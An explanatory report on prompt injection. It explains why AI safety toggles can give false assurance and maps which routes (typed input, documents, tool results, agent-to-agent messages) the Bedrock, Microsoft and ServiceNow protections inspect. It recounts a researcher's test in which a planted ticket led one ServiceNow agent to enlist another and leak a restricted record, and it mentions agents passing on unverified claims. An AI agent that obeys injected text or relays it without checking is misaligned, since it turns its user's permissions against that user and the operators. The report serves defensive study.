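# False assurance from AI safety settings: when a protection is on but attacks arrive by another route

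## Prompt injection and the routes by which it reaches an AI system

Prompt injection is text that makes an AI system follow instructions its user or operator did not intend. A user may type it, but it can also be in an email, a web page, a database record or a message from another AI system. The term dates from 2022. Vendors of AI products now offer protections against prompt injection, many of them as safety toggles, which are named settings that a user or administrator can switch on or off. A toggle may work as designed and still miss hostile text that arrives by a route it does not check. People who see that the setting is on may not know this.

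### One stream of text

A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. That sequence contains the developer's instructions, the user's question and any documents the software has fetched. Developers tag each part with a role and train the model to give some roles more authority than others. For example, the model should use text returned by a tool as information but not follow instructions in it. Models do not reliably go by these tags. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured the internal states of several models and found that they identify the role behind a passage largely by its style, regardless of its tag.

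Prompt injection looks much like SQL injection, in which an attacker enters text into a web form and the database runs part of it as a command. Programmers solved SQL injection with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance so that nothing a visitor enters can become part of it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned against expecting a similar cure for language models. He points out that a database engine handles commands and data differently, while inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". Detecting attacks, training the model to favour its proper instructions and marking the data as data all add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology lacks.

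David C thinks it "very possible" that prompt injection will never be fully fixed. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, calls prevention impossible in the general case, though he adds that blocking it in specific cases is getting much better. His general claim seems too strong if it covers every possible design. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes a change to the model's architecture. An ordinary model represents a word the same way whether it appears in an instruction or in a document, whereas the modified model rotates the vectors that represent data, so the two differ from the first layer on. In tests, the modified models separated instructions from data better, even without safety training. That is a good reason not to assume the problem is permanent, but it falls well short of the guarantee that a parameterised query gives.

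The leading models have become much harder to fool. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a later benchmark that grew out of the competition, Anthropic reported in July 2026 that an attacker with 15 tries had a 2.0% chance of success against its Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. Anthropic has since described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on that benchmark. A sentence injected into a document will therefore rarely take over a current model. Whether that is good enough depends on how often an attacker can try and what the model is able to do when an attack succeeds.

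### From a wrong answer to a wrong action

A chatbot that only writes replies can, at worst, mislead the person who reads them. An agent is a model with tools. It can search a mailbox, change a record or send a message, and the software around it carries out the calls it makes. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), an attacker needs both a source, meaning a way to get text to the model, and a sink, meaning a capability that does damage in the wrong context. David C advises sizing the risk by imagining that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. That access can be extensive for coding agents on a worker's own machine, because they generally run with all of their user's privileges, as Google Cloud notes.

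In computer security, a program in this position is called a confused deputy. Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes an accident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the staff had given it permission to write there. One customer entered the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, as the output file. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions, found them sufficient and let it overwrite the billing records.

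Hardy explains that the compiler was acting for two parties, with authority from each and "no way to keep them apart". His remedy was the capability, a token that identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file and receive another from the customer for the debugging output. A customer with no right to write to the billing file could not have given the compiler a token for it.

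Writers on AI agents use the term "confused deputy" in different ways. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) reserves it for an agent that uses its own wide permissions to serve a legitimate user who lacks them. In *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), it means an agent that injected content has steered toward an attacker's goal: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) holds that this too is a confused deputy in the original sense, because untrusted input induces a process to use authority it holds for someone else. In all these cases the permission check passes, so a system that checks only permissions detects no problem. David C adds that Hardy's compiler at Tymshare could be repaired, whereas a language model is "inherently confusable", so designers are left to limit what a confused model can do.

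### Four routes into one office assistant

An AI assistant in a company's facilities office might read tickets about broken chairs and late deliveries, and update records, including a ticket's priority. The harm in this example is mild. A ticket moves to the top of the queue although nobody in charge decided that it should.

In direct injection, the person using the system writes the injected text and enters it through the prompt, where a designer would look for it first. For example, an employee might type a message that gets the assistant to mark his own ticket as urgent. If the assistant works with the employee's permissions, the employee gains little, because the system would refuse the change whether he or the assistant attempted it. If the assistant works through its own account with wider rights, the employee can use those rights to make a change he couldn't make himself, much as the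 Tymshare customer did.

Indirect injection comes from a third party who never uses the assistant. Suppose a supplier files a ticket whose description includes text addressed to any AI that may read it. When a clerk asks the assistant to review the morning's tickets, the text enters as the result of a tool call, and the assistant acts on it with the clerk's permissions, even though the clerk typed nothing unusual. Greshake, Endres and colleagues named this route in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They noted that people had previously assumed the attacker was the one prompting the model. They showed that text planted where a model would later retrieve it could take control of real products, including the GPT-4 version of Bing's chat. They also remarked that some systems at the time did not apply their input filters to retrieved text at all. In those systems, an injection could reach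 the model even with the filter on.

In second-order injection, the injected text takes effect later and against a different victim. For example, the clerk's assistant might only file the description from the supplier's ticket in the supplier's record. Three weeks later, the head of facilities, who may change any record in the building, asks for a review of all suppliers. Her agent reads the stored text and acts on it with her permissions. The supplier still wrote the text, but it now comes from the company's own database, and the session in which it arrived has ended. Second-order injection is not sharply distinct from ordinary indirect injection, because any ticket is stored for at least a moment. The useful test is whether the text outlasts the session in which it arrived and takes effect in an agent working for someone else.

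Injection attacks through stored data also predate language models. Chris Anley (2002), in *New SQL Injection Whitepaper*, announced a paper on database attacks that covered "second-order SQL injection". Dahse and Holz (2014), in *Static Detection of Second-Order Vulnerabilities in Web Applications*, define second-order vulnerabilities as those in which an application first stores a payload and later uses it in a security-critical operation. Their program traced what each application wrote to storage and where it read the same data back, and it found 159 such flaws in six popular web applications. A check on incoming data could easily miss them, because the danger appeared only when one part of the code read what another had written. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues foresaw an AI equivalent, in which a model writes an injection into a memory that other applications share. Google Cloud now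 warns its customers that its file storage and BigQuery, its data warehouse, may contain hostile text.

In agent-relayed injection, the injected text reaches the agent that acts through another agent. Suppose that, as a precaution, the office has one agent that reads tickets but cannot change anything, and a second that updates records when the first asks it to. If the supplier's text influences the reading agent, that agent may ask the second, in its own words, to raise the priority. The updating agent receives the request as a message from inside the system and makes the change with its own permissions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes the failure to the receiving agent treating the request as authorized, since developers do not generally train models to question the authority behind a prompt. A disclosure about ServiceNow's workplace software describes the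 same route, with one agent enlisting another while a protection was on.

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, call for two separate maps of a system, one of who passed authority to whom and one of where each piece of content came from. The relayed request looks valid on the first map because the office authorised the reading agent, and the reading agent may ask for updates. Only the second map shows that the reason for the request came from a supplier.

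*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that attacks on a test system of six agents succeeded 31% of the time through messages between agents and 44% of the time through the responses of outside services. These rates come from one purpose-built system and are little evidence of the rate in any product, but they do show that the message route works often enough to need its own defence. The message route has also had less scrutiny. When Anthropic had its model Mythos 5 review a draft of the alignment assessment for Opus 5, the review criticised the draft's thin coverage of multi-agent settings and cited early signs that Opus 5 can pass on claims from subordinate agents without verifying them.

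### Threat models and false assurance

Every protection is designed for a limited set of attackers, routes and harms, called its threat model. A well-stated threat model includes its limits, as in the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues. Their attacker controls a fixed part of one outside source, such as an email or a web page, can read the conversation so far, and has one turn to succeed. The researchers call the resulting rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks and state that they did not study attackers who adapt over several turns. A low score in this competition is therefore evidence about indirect injection, but it does not show what happens when text sits in a supplier's record for three weeks.

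Suppose the facilities office turns on a protection designed to guard against misbehaving employees. It uses a detector, a model that scores text for signs of attack, which works well on whatever people type into the chat box. The head of facilities sees "prompt injection protection: on" in the settings and concludes that supplier tickets are safe to process.

This is false assurance, in which someone sees that a protection is on and so believes that it covers more than it does. For this to happen, the protection must be on and working as designed, someone must believe that it covers more than it was designed to, and the gap must allow harm. If the head of facilities knew that the detector ignored tickets and she accepted the risk, there would be a gap but no false assurance. If the assistant could only display tickets, she would still be mistaken, but the supplier could not use her mistake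 to jump the queue.

The mistaken belief is easy to form, partly because vendors use the same terms differently. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses the term only for text from a third party, someone who is neither the user nor the AI. Microsoft's Prompt Shields feature covers both "user prompt attacks", in which the user is the attacker, and "document attacks", in which a third party is. An administrator who learned the term from one company may well misread another's settings page.

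Other failures can produce the same wrongly prioritised ticket but need different remedies. If the detector crashes on long messages and lets them through, it has a software defect that keeps it from working as designed, and a patch will fix it.

A configuration error is a failure to use coverage that the product already has. Microsoft's advice for customers whose Prompt Shields miss an expected attack is mostly to check that the guardrail is assigned to the right deployment and inspects the place where the attacks occur, either user input or tool responses. An administrator who left tool responses unselected can fix this in a minute. The distinction between a configuration error and a misunderstanding of coverage is less clear if she left them out because the feature's name led her to think they were included. She then has the same mistaken belief as the head of facilities, and the only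 difference is that her product has a setting to include them.

An attack may also succeed on a route that the protection covers. Anthropic tested Opus 5 on coding tasks with and without added probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. An automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. It succeeded at least once in 13 scenarios without the probes and in 4 with them. In those 4, the attack text passed through a place the probes covered, but they failed to stop it. Better detection is the natural response to such failures, but it would not help the facilities office, where the supplier's ticket never passes through the detector.

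False assurance can also arise when nobody has changed the protection. Hardy insisted that the compiler's code was correct when written, and that it "became wrong" the day the staff gave the compiler its licence to write in the system directory. Similarly, the facilities assistant may have spent its first year only reading tickets, with the detector on the chat box and little for a supplier to gain from an attack. Then someone in IT gives it the tool that updates records. A supplier now has more to gain, but the detector works as well as it did the day before, and the settings page still shows it as on.

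## What a prompt-injection setting inspects when it is switched on

A prompt-injection detector scores only the text that the surrounding software sends it. An administrator who switches on the setting accepts decisions about which text the detector receives, how suspicious that text must look to be flagged, and what the software does next. Vendors make these decisions differently and leave some to the customer.

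### How a detector works

When an employee types a message to the facilities assistant, the software sends a copy to the detector before the message reaches the model. The place in the data flow where this happens is called an inspection point. The software could also inspect a tool call before the agent makes it, the result the tool returns, or the agent's final reply. The detector scores only text that passes through an active inspection point.

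Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells the scoring step on its own. According to AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*, a developer sends in text and gets back a number between 0 and 1 for each check, and the service doesn't block or change anything. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) lists separate checks for three kinds of attack: jailbreaks, which try to get round a model's safety training; prompt injection; and attempts to extract the developer's instructions.

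The software then compares the score with a threshold. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a supplier's ticket with injected text scores 0.8, and an employee's harmless note asking the office to ignore her last ticket, because the chair is fixed, scores 0.6. A threshold of 0.7 would stop only the supplier's ticket. A threshold of 0.5 would stop both, and 0.9 would stop neither. Nobody knows in advance how future messages will score, so whoever sets the threshold has to balance missed attacks against interrupted work. Many customers never see a number. Amazon's main product offers the levels None, Low, Medium and High, while Microsoft's Prompt Shields reports only whether it detected an attack.

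The last step is to act on what was detected. Blocking keeps the text from the model or withholds the reply, while logging records the detection and lets the work continue. Microsoft returns separate values for "detected" and "filtered". In its sample response the first is true and the second false, which means the software detected the attack but let it through. A log can help someone investigate afterwards, but it doesn't stop the supplier's ticket from going to the top of the queue.

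Inspection also takes time. Microsoft estimates that each inspection point adds 50 to 100 milliseconds, and it advises busy applications to start with only the essential controls. An agent can take dozens of steps to answer one request, and 30 tool calls with a check before and after each would add three to six seconds. So a vendor or developer may have an ordinary reason to leave some inspection points off.

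### Amazon Bedrock

Bedrock is the AWS service companies use to build applications on models from several developers. A customer creates a guardrail, which is a set of filters that can include one for prompt attacks. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* defines prompt attacks as "user prompts" and prompt injection as something the user writes. By this definition, the supplier's ticket isn't a prompt attack, because the clerk who uses the assistant didn't write it.

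A developer's instructions can resemble an attack, because both tell the model what role to play. AWS therefore asks developers to put tags around the user's text, and the prompt-attack filter examines only the tagged text. On InvokeModel and its streaming version, if the tags are missing, the filter examines no text, even when the customer has created the guardrail, set the filter to High and chosen Block.

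An ordinary test could easily miss an inactive prompt-attack filter. AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* explains that when a prompt contains no tags, the guardrail processes all of it, but without the prompt-attack filter. A developer who tests an untagged application with an insult may well see the guardrail intervene and conclude that the whole guardrail is working.

Developers also decide what to tag. In one AWS example, an application retrieves documents to help answer a question. AWS suggests that the developer may need to check only the question, because the search results come from "trusted sources". The facilities office could reasonably put its supplier database in that category, and then its detector would never check the text that the supplier left there three weeks earlier. *Securing Amazon Bedrock Agents*, an AWS guide reposted by HKU SPACE AI Hub, instead tells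 developers to tag retrieved documents, responses from outside services and even earlier model output as user input, so that the filter examines them. Both pieces of advice concern the same filter, so an administrator who checks only whether it is on can't tell which one the developer followed.

A third interface, Converse, is meant for conversational applications and checks the user's messages without requiring tags. According to AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*, when the application uses tools, the guardrail evaluates prompts and the text of the model's replies, but not the results that tools return, the descriptions of the tools, or the arguments the model passes to them. These exclusions apply to every filter in the guardrail. An assistant that reads tickets through a tool would therefore receive the supplier's text in a tool result, which the guardrail does not evaluate.

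AWS is less clear about what happens when a developer marks only part of a Converse message. It says the guardrail skips everything outside the marked blocks "entirely", but later on the same page says some filters, such as a list of forbidden words, still examine unmarked text. A developer can get some direct evidence by turning on tracing, which shows how many characters the guardrail checked. In AWS's sample response, it checked 39 of 72 characters.

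AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* explains that guardrails protect "the model boundary", meaning the prompts that go into a model and the replies that come out. In a system of several agents, they "don't inspect data flowing between agents at the tool layer". AWS supplies code for three more checkpoints, which cover incoming messages, the arguments of a tool call before it runs, and its result afterwards, but developers have to add them to their own agents.

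Developers would do well to test the guardrail's checks on tool results. The sample code submits tool results under the guardrail's output policies, but the request format that AWS publishes for the prompt-attack filter has settings only for input. A developer who copies the code may therefore get a check that looks for offensive or private content in tool results but not for prompt injection.

AWS has been adding other ways to cover tools. Developers can call the scoring service after a tool returns its result. They can also enforce guardrail checks at a gateway between the agent and its tools. This enforcement works outside the agent's own code, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026). AiSeek's *Amazon Bedrock adds session-aware guardrails in gated preview* (2026) reports that on 29 November 2026 AWS announced a check that takes earlier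 turns into account and looks for attacks hidden in tool results. Only approved customers in two US regions can use it so far.

According to AWS's *Prompt injection security*, customers are responsible for preventing prompt injection, and guardrails can "help". The page compares the problem to SQL injection, a comparison David C warned against, and recommends that customers clean their input and use parameterised queries.

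### Microsoft Prompt Shields

Prompt Shields is part of Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building AI applications. Unlike Bedrock's filter, it has a separate control for document attacks. Foundry supports four inspection points: user input, tool calls, tool responses and final output. The control for user prompt attacks works only on user input, but the one for document attacks can also examine tool responses, so it could catch the supplier's ticket when a tool returns it.

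Guardrails in Microsoft Foundry inspect tool responses only if the customer has selected them as an inspection point. Inspection of tool calls and responses is still in preview, Microsoft's term for features it has not fully released. It works only for agents developed in Foundry's own agent service. A company can use Foundry's control panel to register an agent built elsewhere, but the guardrails will not apply to it.

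When an application calls a model directly, without an agent, what Microsoft's protection inspects depends on how the developer formats the input. The protection scans the latest user message for attacks, but it checks a retrieved web page or email for indirect attacks only if the developer marks that text as a document. As with Bedrock's tags, the person who switches the protection on may not be the one who writes the code that marks the text.

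An administrator who keeps the default settings has a protection called Prompt Shields, but it checks only what users type. Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, which covers the older version of the Foundry portal, describes Prompt Shields as "on by default". A table on the same page lists the shield for direct attacks as on and the shield for indirect attacks as off. A newer list of Microsoft's default policies includes user prompt injection and has no entry for document attacks.

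In Microsoft's system, a guardrail assigned to an agent completely replaces the one on the underlying model. Suppose the facilities office has turned on document protection for its assistant's model. Someone then gives the assistant a new guardrail that is stricter about offensive language but doesn't cover document attacks. The model's settings page still shows document protection as on, but the assistant no longer has it.

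An agent without its own guardrail normally inherits the model's. But Microsoft's *Add a content safety guardrail to a hosted agent* warns that a hosted agent, which the customer supplies as packaged software for Microsoft to run, has no guardrail if the developer leaves out the guardrail setting. If the developer includes the setting but names no policy, Microsoft applies its default policy.

Foundry also offers Spotlighting, which protects against indirect injection without a score or a threshold. It converts documents into base-64, an encoding that uses a restricted set of letters, digits and symbols. The converted text looks very different from the user's request, which helps the model treat it as less trustworthy. Microsoft leaves Spotlighting off by default. It makes documents longer and therefore more expensive to process, and the model sometimes mentions the encoding in its replies.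 It is also unavailable for agents, where an injected document can do the most harm.

A customer can set a model's guardrail to annotate, which reports an attack without blocking it, but the only setting for agents is annotate and block, which also blocks any attack the guardrail detects.

### ServiceNow's Now Assist Guardian

ServiceNow makes software that companies use to manage tickets, staff requests and customer cases. Now Assist is its family of generative AI features, and Now Assist Guardian provides three guardrails for them. According to ServiceNow's *Now Assist Guardian* (2026), the offensive-content guardrail covers certain features, the sensitive-topic guardrail covers only conversations with the company's Virtual Agent chatbot, and prompt-injection detection covers "all generative AI applications and features".

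This is the broadest scope that any of the three vendors states, but it is defined by product. ServiceNow trained the detector on kinds of attack such as role playing, paraphrasing and persuasion. ServiceNow does not specify whether the detector examines stored records, tool results or messages between agents. For features such as summarising a case, the guardrail runs on the input and output of each request to the model. If the request contains a supplier's ticket, the detector presumably scores the ticket too. It is less clear what happens to a record that an agent fetches partway through a longer task.

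Prompt-injection protection is on by default, but ServiceNow's *Configure prompt injection attack protection* (2026) explains that by default Guardian only logs attempts. Customers choose blocking separately, under "Detection impact". ServiceNow advises them to review the logs before they turn on blocking, which is sensible, because a detector that blocks many harmless requests would soon annoy staff. Until they do, Guardian could detect and log the supplier's injection while the ticket still went to the top of the queue.

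The instructions for AI agents could mislead in the other direction, because someone who read only the summaries might not realise that prompt-injection protection extends to agents. ServiceNow's *Enable Now Assist Guardian for AI agents* (2026) opens by describing a feature that blocks offensive messages sent by human agents, the staff who handle requests. ServiceNow's *AI threat protection* (2026) also mentions only offensive messages when it describes Guardian for AI agents. But the second step of the instructions covers prompt injection and sends the administrator to the general settings page. That step describes the system as designed to "block the conversation" and does not repeat that the default is only to log.

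A customer can configure prompt-injection detection in ServiceNow's Guardian for the whole installation or for a single feature, and if the two settings conflict, ServiceNow applies the more protective one. In Foundry, by contrast, a weaker guardrail on an agent replaces a stronger one on its model. An administrator who moves between the two products could easily expect the wrong behavior.

Two customers with the same setting may have different detectors. ServiceNow's *Now Assist Guardian Model Card* lists two models behind the feature: VirtueGuard-Text-Lite, from Virtue AI, and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. ServiceNow's *Setup a Guardrail Service Provider* (2026) explains that administrators can choose another provider, with one active at a time. The model card credits VirtueGuard with "Comprehensive Coverage", meaning that it recognises both obvious and subtle kinds of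 harmful content. The card gives no detection rates and does not list the routes on which Guardian uses the model.

### Covered products and covered routes

A list of covered products shows an administrator where a protection is installed, but not which text it examines there. The list can be accurate even if an attack arrives in text the protection doesn't examine. The table compares the three protections by route, based on the vendors' documentation.

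| Where the hostile text is | Bedrock guardrail | Prompt Shields | Now Assist Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's message | Yes, but two interfaces require tags | Yes, by default on models | Yes; logs by default |
| A document the developer places in the prompt | Depends on how the developer marks it | Yes, with document protection on and the text marked | Not specified |
| A tool result | No on Converse; developers can add a check | Agents only, in preview, if the customer selects it | Not specified |
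| A message from another agent | Not at the tool layer | No separate inspection point | Not specified |

The table has no row for second-order injection because stored text reaches the model as a document or a tool result, just as new text does, and needs no separate inspection point. The detector does need to examine the text when an agent reads it. A check that runs only when the supplier submits the ticket gives the detector one chance to catch the attack, and it misses records that were already in the database when the company switched the protection on.

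Agent-relayed injection is harder to detect, and inspecting the route it takes does not guarantee a useful detection rate. In the facilities office, the updating agent's software could send the reading agent's request to a detector. But the two agents exchange similar requests all day, so this one may contain nothing for the detector to flag.

### How the mix of attacks changes the result

Coverage has two parts, the routes that a protection acts on and how often it succeeds on each. A simple formula combines them:

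Share stopped = sum over all routes of (share of attacks on the route × inspected × detection rate)

Here "inspected" is 1 if the detector examines the route and 0 otherwise. The formula assumes that the software blocks everything the detector catches.

Suppose a hypothetical company faces 100 attacks, of which 20 are typed, 50 are in documents, and 30 arrive through another agent. Its detector catches 90% of the typed attacks and 60% of those in documents, but does not inspect messages between agents. Later the company connects more agents to each other, and the mix of attacks shifts.

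| Route | Detection rate | Attacks at first | Stopped at first | Attacks later | Stopped later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 90% | 20 | 18 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Document | 60% | 50 | 30 | 35 | 21 |
| Agent-relayed | Not inspected | 30 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 48 | 100 | 25.5 |

The share of attacks stopped falls from 48% to 25.5%, although nobody has changed the setting and the detector is as good as before. The protection as a whole has lost almost half its effect, but the company might not notice. If its security team tested the detector only on text that the detector examines, the team would see only a small decline, from about 69% of attacks caught (48 of 70) to 64% (25.5 of 40).

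With the later mix of attacks, the company would stop more attacks by starting to inspect messages between agents than by improving its detection of typed attacks. Raising the detection rate for typed attacks from 90% to 99% would stop fewer than 0.5 more attacks per hundred. Even a perfect detector on both inspected routes would stop only 40 per hundred. Inspecting messages between agents and catching just 30% of the attacks there would stop another 18.

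The action setting matters just as much. If the company had set its document protection to log, the detector would still have caught 48 attacks at first, but the software would have stopped only the 18 typed ones.

Real figures would be less tidy, because detection rates depend on which attacks a tester tries, and the mix of routes depends partly on the attackers. An attacker who discovers that nobody inspects messages between agents has good reason to use that route every time, and the protection would then stop none of that attacker's attempts. The formula also counts attempts rather than damage. An attack that gets past the detector may still fail because the model ignores it or because a capability restriction has removed the tool it needed.

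## The ServiceNow case: protection on, one agent enlisting another

In November 2025, Aaron Costello, then chief of security research at the software-security company AppOmni, published a test in which an attack on ServiceNow's Now Assist passed through a stored record and then through a second agent. ServiceNow's prompt-injection protection was on throughout.

Costello used two ready-made agents from ServiceNow. One reads support tickets and categorises them, and the other can read, create and update records. Only an administrator had access to them. Costello also set up a low-privileged account that could file tickets but couldn't read other people's, and used it to file a ticket containing hostile text. When the administrator's first agent read the ticket, the text led it to enlist the second. The agents then copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the low-privileged user's own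 ticket, where that user could read them. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user an administrator's role and to email the contents of records out of the system.

The attack was both second-order and agent-relayed. Costello ran it as an experiment and reported no real victims. The AI Agent Index, an independent catalogue of agents, therefore lists it as "risk research, not an incident report" in its ServiceNow entry, *AI Agents*.

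### Agent discovery and its defaults

Now Assist has a feature called agent discovery, which lets one agent call on another even if nobody has put the two in the same workflow. When an agent can't finish a task alone, a component called the Orchestrator searches for another that can help. AppOmni lists three conditions for this, and ServiceNow's defaults met all of them. The underlying language model must support discovery, and both models that customers could choose did. The agents must belong to the same team, and ServiceNow automatically groups agents that a customer deploys to the same chat assistant. Each agent must be marked as discoverable, which ServiceNow does when the customer publishes it.

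An administrator can therefore connect a harmless agent to a powerful one without deciding to. For example, if she publishes a ticket reader to the company's chat assistant in March and a record updater in June, the ticket reader can then send tasks to the record updater.

Another default is that an agent runs with the permissions of the person who started it. This is usually sensible, but it guards against misuse by the person who gives the agent a task, and in Costello's test that person was the administrator. ServiceNow's access controls blocked the low-privileged user from opening the restricted ticket directly. They let the agents read it because the administrator was allowed to, just as Tymshare's system let the compiler overwrite the billing file.

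Customers can instead give an agent a fixed identity with its own roles, which ServiceNow calls an "AI user". If that identity has only a few roles, the agent could do little damage even when an administrator runs it. But ServiceNow presents this option mainly as a way to give an agent more access than its users have, and that extra access would leave the agent open to direct injection.

### What AppOmni recommended

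AppOmni advises customers to run powerful tools, such as those that change records or send email, in supervised mode, where a person must approve each action. According to Costello, these attacks succeed only when tools run fully autonomously. An administrator who had asked for a ticket to be categorised would have good reason to be suspicious if the agent asked for approval to copy text from a different ticket. She might be less alert if she approved fifty routine edits a day. ServiceNow has a property that makes supervised tools run autonomously. It is off by default, and AppOmni advises leaving it off.

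AppOmni also recommends dividing agents into small teams by task, so that an agent that reads tickets can't call on one that changes records. Costello acknowledges that some risk remains, because a successful attack can still use whatever the agents on that team can do. Separating teams also loses some of the convenience that discovery was meant to provide. Still, separate teams and supervised mode have an important advantage over a detector because neither depends on recognising hostile text.

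The last recommendation is to monitor what agents do, and AppOmni sells a product for that. On the day Costello's article appeared, AppOmni (2025) announced AgentGuard, a monitoring and blocking service for ServiceNow's agents, and cited his research as part of the basis for it. AppOmni later wrote that the findings "validated the need" for such a product. This commercial interest is a good reason to be wary of Costello's broader claims, such as his statement to The Hacker News that organisations that don't closely examine their configurations are "likely already at risk". He gave no figures for how many have the risky combination of settings. The commercial interest is a much weaker reason to doubt the test itself, because ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour, and customers can use supervised mode and separate teams without buying anything from AppOmni.

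AgentGuard is partly a detector. It classifies prompts, and customers can set it to block them or only raise an alert. A buyer would need to ask the same questions about it as about ServiceNow's own protection, starting with which text it inspects.

### ServiceNow's reply

ServiceNow's security team told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and the company updated its documentation. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* gives the same account of the company's response. Costello also told The Hacker News, "It isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior", and attributed it to default settings.

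ServiceNow has a fair case. Customers use discovery so that agents will find and help one another. The agents stayed within the permissions of the person who ran them, and supervised mode was available. ServiceNow had also warned that its Guardian detector might miss some attempts. Its case is weaker on the defaults, because ServiceNow chose the settings for grouping, discoverability and agent identity, and a customer who never looked at them had accepted all three without being asked.

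ServiceNow responds differently when it considers something a defect. CyberScoop's article is mainly about another AppOmni finding, a flaw that could have let outsiders impersonate legitimate users. On 30 October 2025, ServiceNow fixed that flaw on most of the systems it hosts. The patch fixed only the impersonation flaw, though a customer who skimmed the article could easily conclude that it also stopped agents from enlisting one another.

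### The documentation before and after

AppOmni wrote that ServiceNow had updated its "on-platform documentation" for clarity, but gave no title or link. The Hacker News went further, reporting that the documentation now states the potential risks more clearly.

ServiceNow's public instructions for the prompt-injection setting became clearer about what it does by default, but neither version discussed here mentions text stored in records or agents that call on other agents. In the version dated July 2025, ServiceNow described the setting as a way to "protect all generative AI applications". It also told administrators that, once the setting was on, they would see an error message when Guardian detected an attack, even though blocking was a separate option. In the version dated March 2026, ServiceNow dropped both statements and made it explicit that the default is to log attacks. It also began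 calling the toggle "protection" instead of "detection", although "detection" is more accurate for a setting that only logs by default.

These changes may be unrelated to the disclosure. The two versions belong to different releases of the software, and the dates on ServiceNow's pages don't reliably show when the company wrote the text. For example, ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* (2025) is dated September but describes a feature the company released in December.

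An administrator would have trouble finding a warning about agent discovery in the other obvious places:

- ServiceNow's *Select channels and status for an AI agent* (2025), dated four days after Costello's article, tells administrators to choose which chat assistants can invoke an agent. It doesn't mention that this choice also puts the agent in a team with others.
- ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents reference* (2025) lists a property that controls agent discovery in the company's Virtual Agent chatbot and gives its default value, with no note about risk.
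- ServiceNow's *Agentic AI security and governance* (2026) describes several layers of control over agents, including Guardian, but doesn't discuss one agent enlisting another.

"On-platform" may mean help text inside the product, which customers would see only after logging in. That could be a good place for the clarification, particularly on the screen where an administrator publishes an agent. It would be less useful to someone still deciding whether to buy the product.

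ServiceNow also made role masking a required setting in a December 2025 release, according to an announcement by Victor Chen, a ServiceNow employee. Role masking limits an agent to some of the roles held by the person running it, so an agent that reads tickets wouldn't gain all the powers of an administrator who used it. Chen didn't present this as a response to AppOmni. But ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents* (2026), which calls the feature role filtering, justifies it with the case of a highly privileged user running an agent that shouldn't have high privileges, which is what happened in Costello's test.

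How much role masking would have helped depends on whether an agent's limits carry forward to another agent it discovers. Chen explains that limits on a workflow carry forward to the agents and tools inside it. If the same is true of discovered agents, and the customer had given the ticket reader no right to edit, the second agent couldn't have made the change. If the second agent instead runs with the roles approved for its own job, it could still have edited records. ServiceNow's guides to access control don't cover this case. The customer also has to choose a narrow set of roles, which a required setting can't ensure.

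ServiceNow has also tightened the rules on who may invoke an agent. On new installations, nobody can invoke an agent until an administrator grants access, while customers who upgrade have to opt in to this restriction. It wouldn't have stopped Costello's attack, because the administrator was allowed to invoke both agents. ServiceNow warns that people often confuse permission to invoke an agent with limits on what the agent can do.

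### What the public account leaves open

Costello reports that the protection was enabled, but doesn't say whether Guardian was set to log or to block, or whether its detector ever received the text of the ticket. At least four explanations fit his account, and they call for different remedies.

| What may have happened | What Guardian's log would show | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The detector never received the text | No detection | Inspect records when an agent reads them |
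| The detector received the text and judged it harmless | No detection | Improve the detector or lower its threshold |
| The detector flagged the text, but Guardian was set to log | A detection | Switch to blocking |
| Guardian was set to block, but acted too late | A detection | Finish the check before the agent acts |

Guardian's default was to log attacks rather than block them, so it quite possibly detected this one and let it through. If so, the customer could already have stopped the attack by switching to blocking, though with some false alarms.

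The detector may well have received the text, since Guardian checks requests to language models and a model can't categorise a ticket without its contents. ServiceNow's claim that Guardian covers all generative AI features doesn't settle the question, and administrators couldn't rely on it, because there were exceptions. In a list of common questions, ServiceNow employee Ashley Snyder says that, as of late 2025, Guardian didn't apply to custom skills that customers built with a tool called Skill Kit. By default, it also doesn't check tools that agents use through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside services. Neither exception seems to explain Costello's result, since he used ServiceNow's own agents on ServiceNow's own records.

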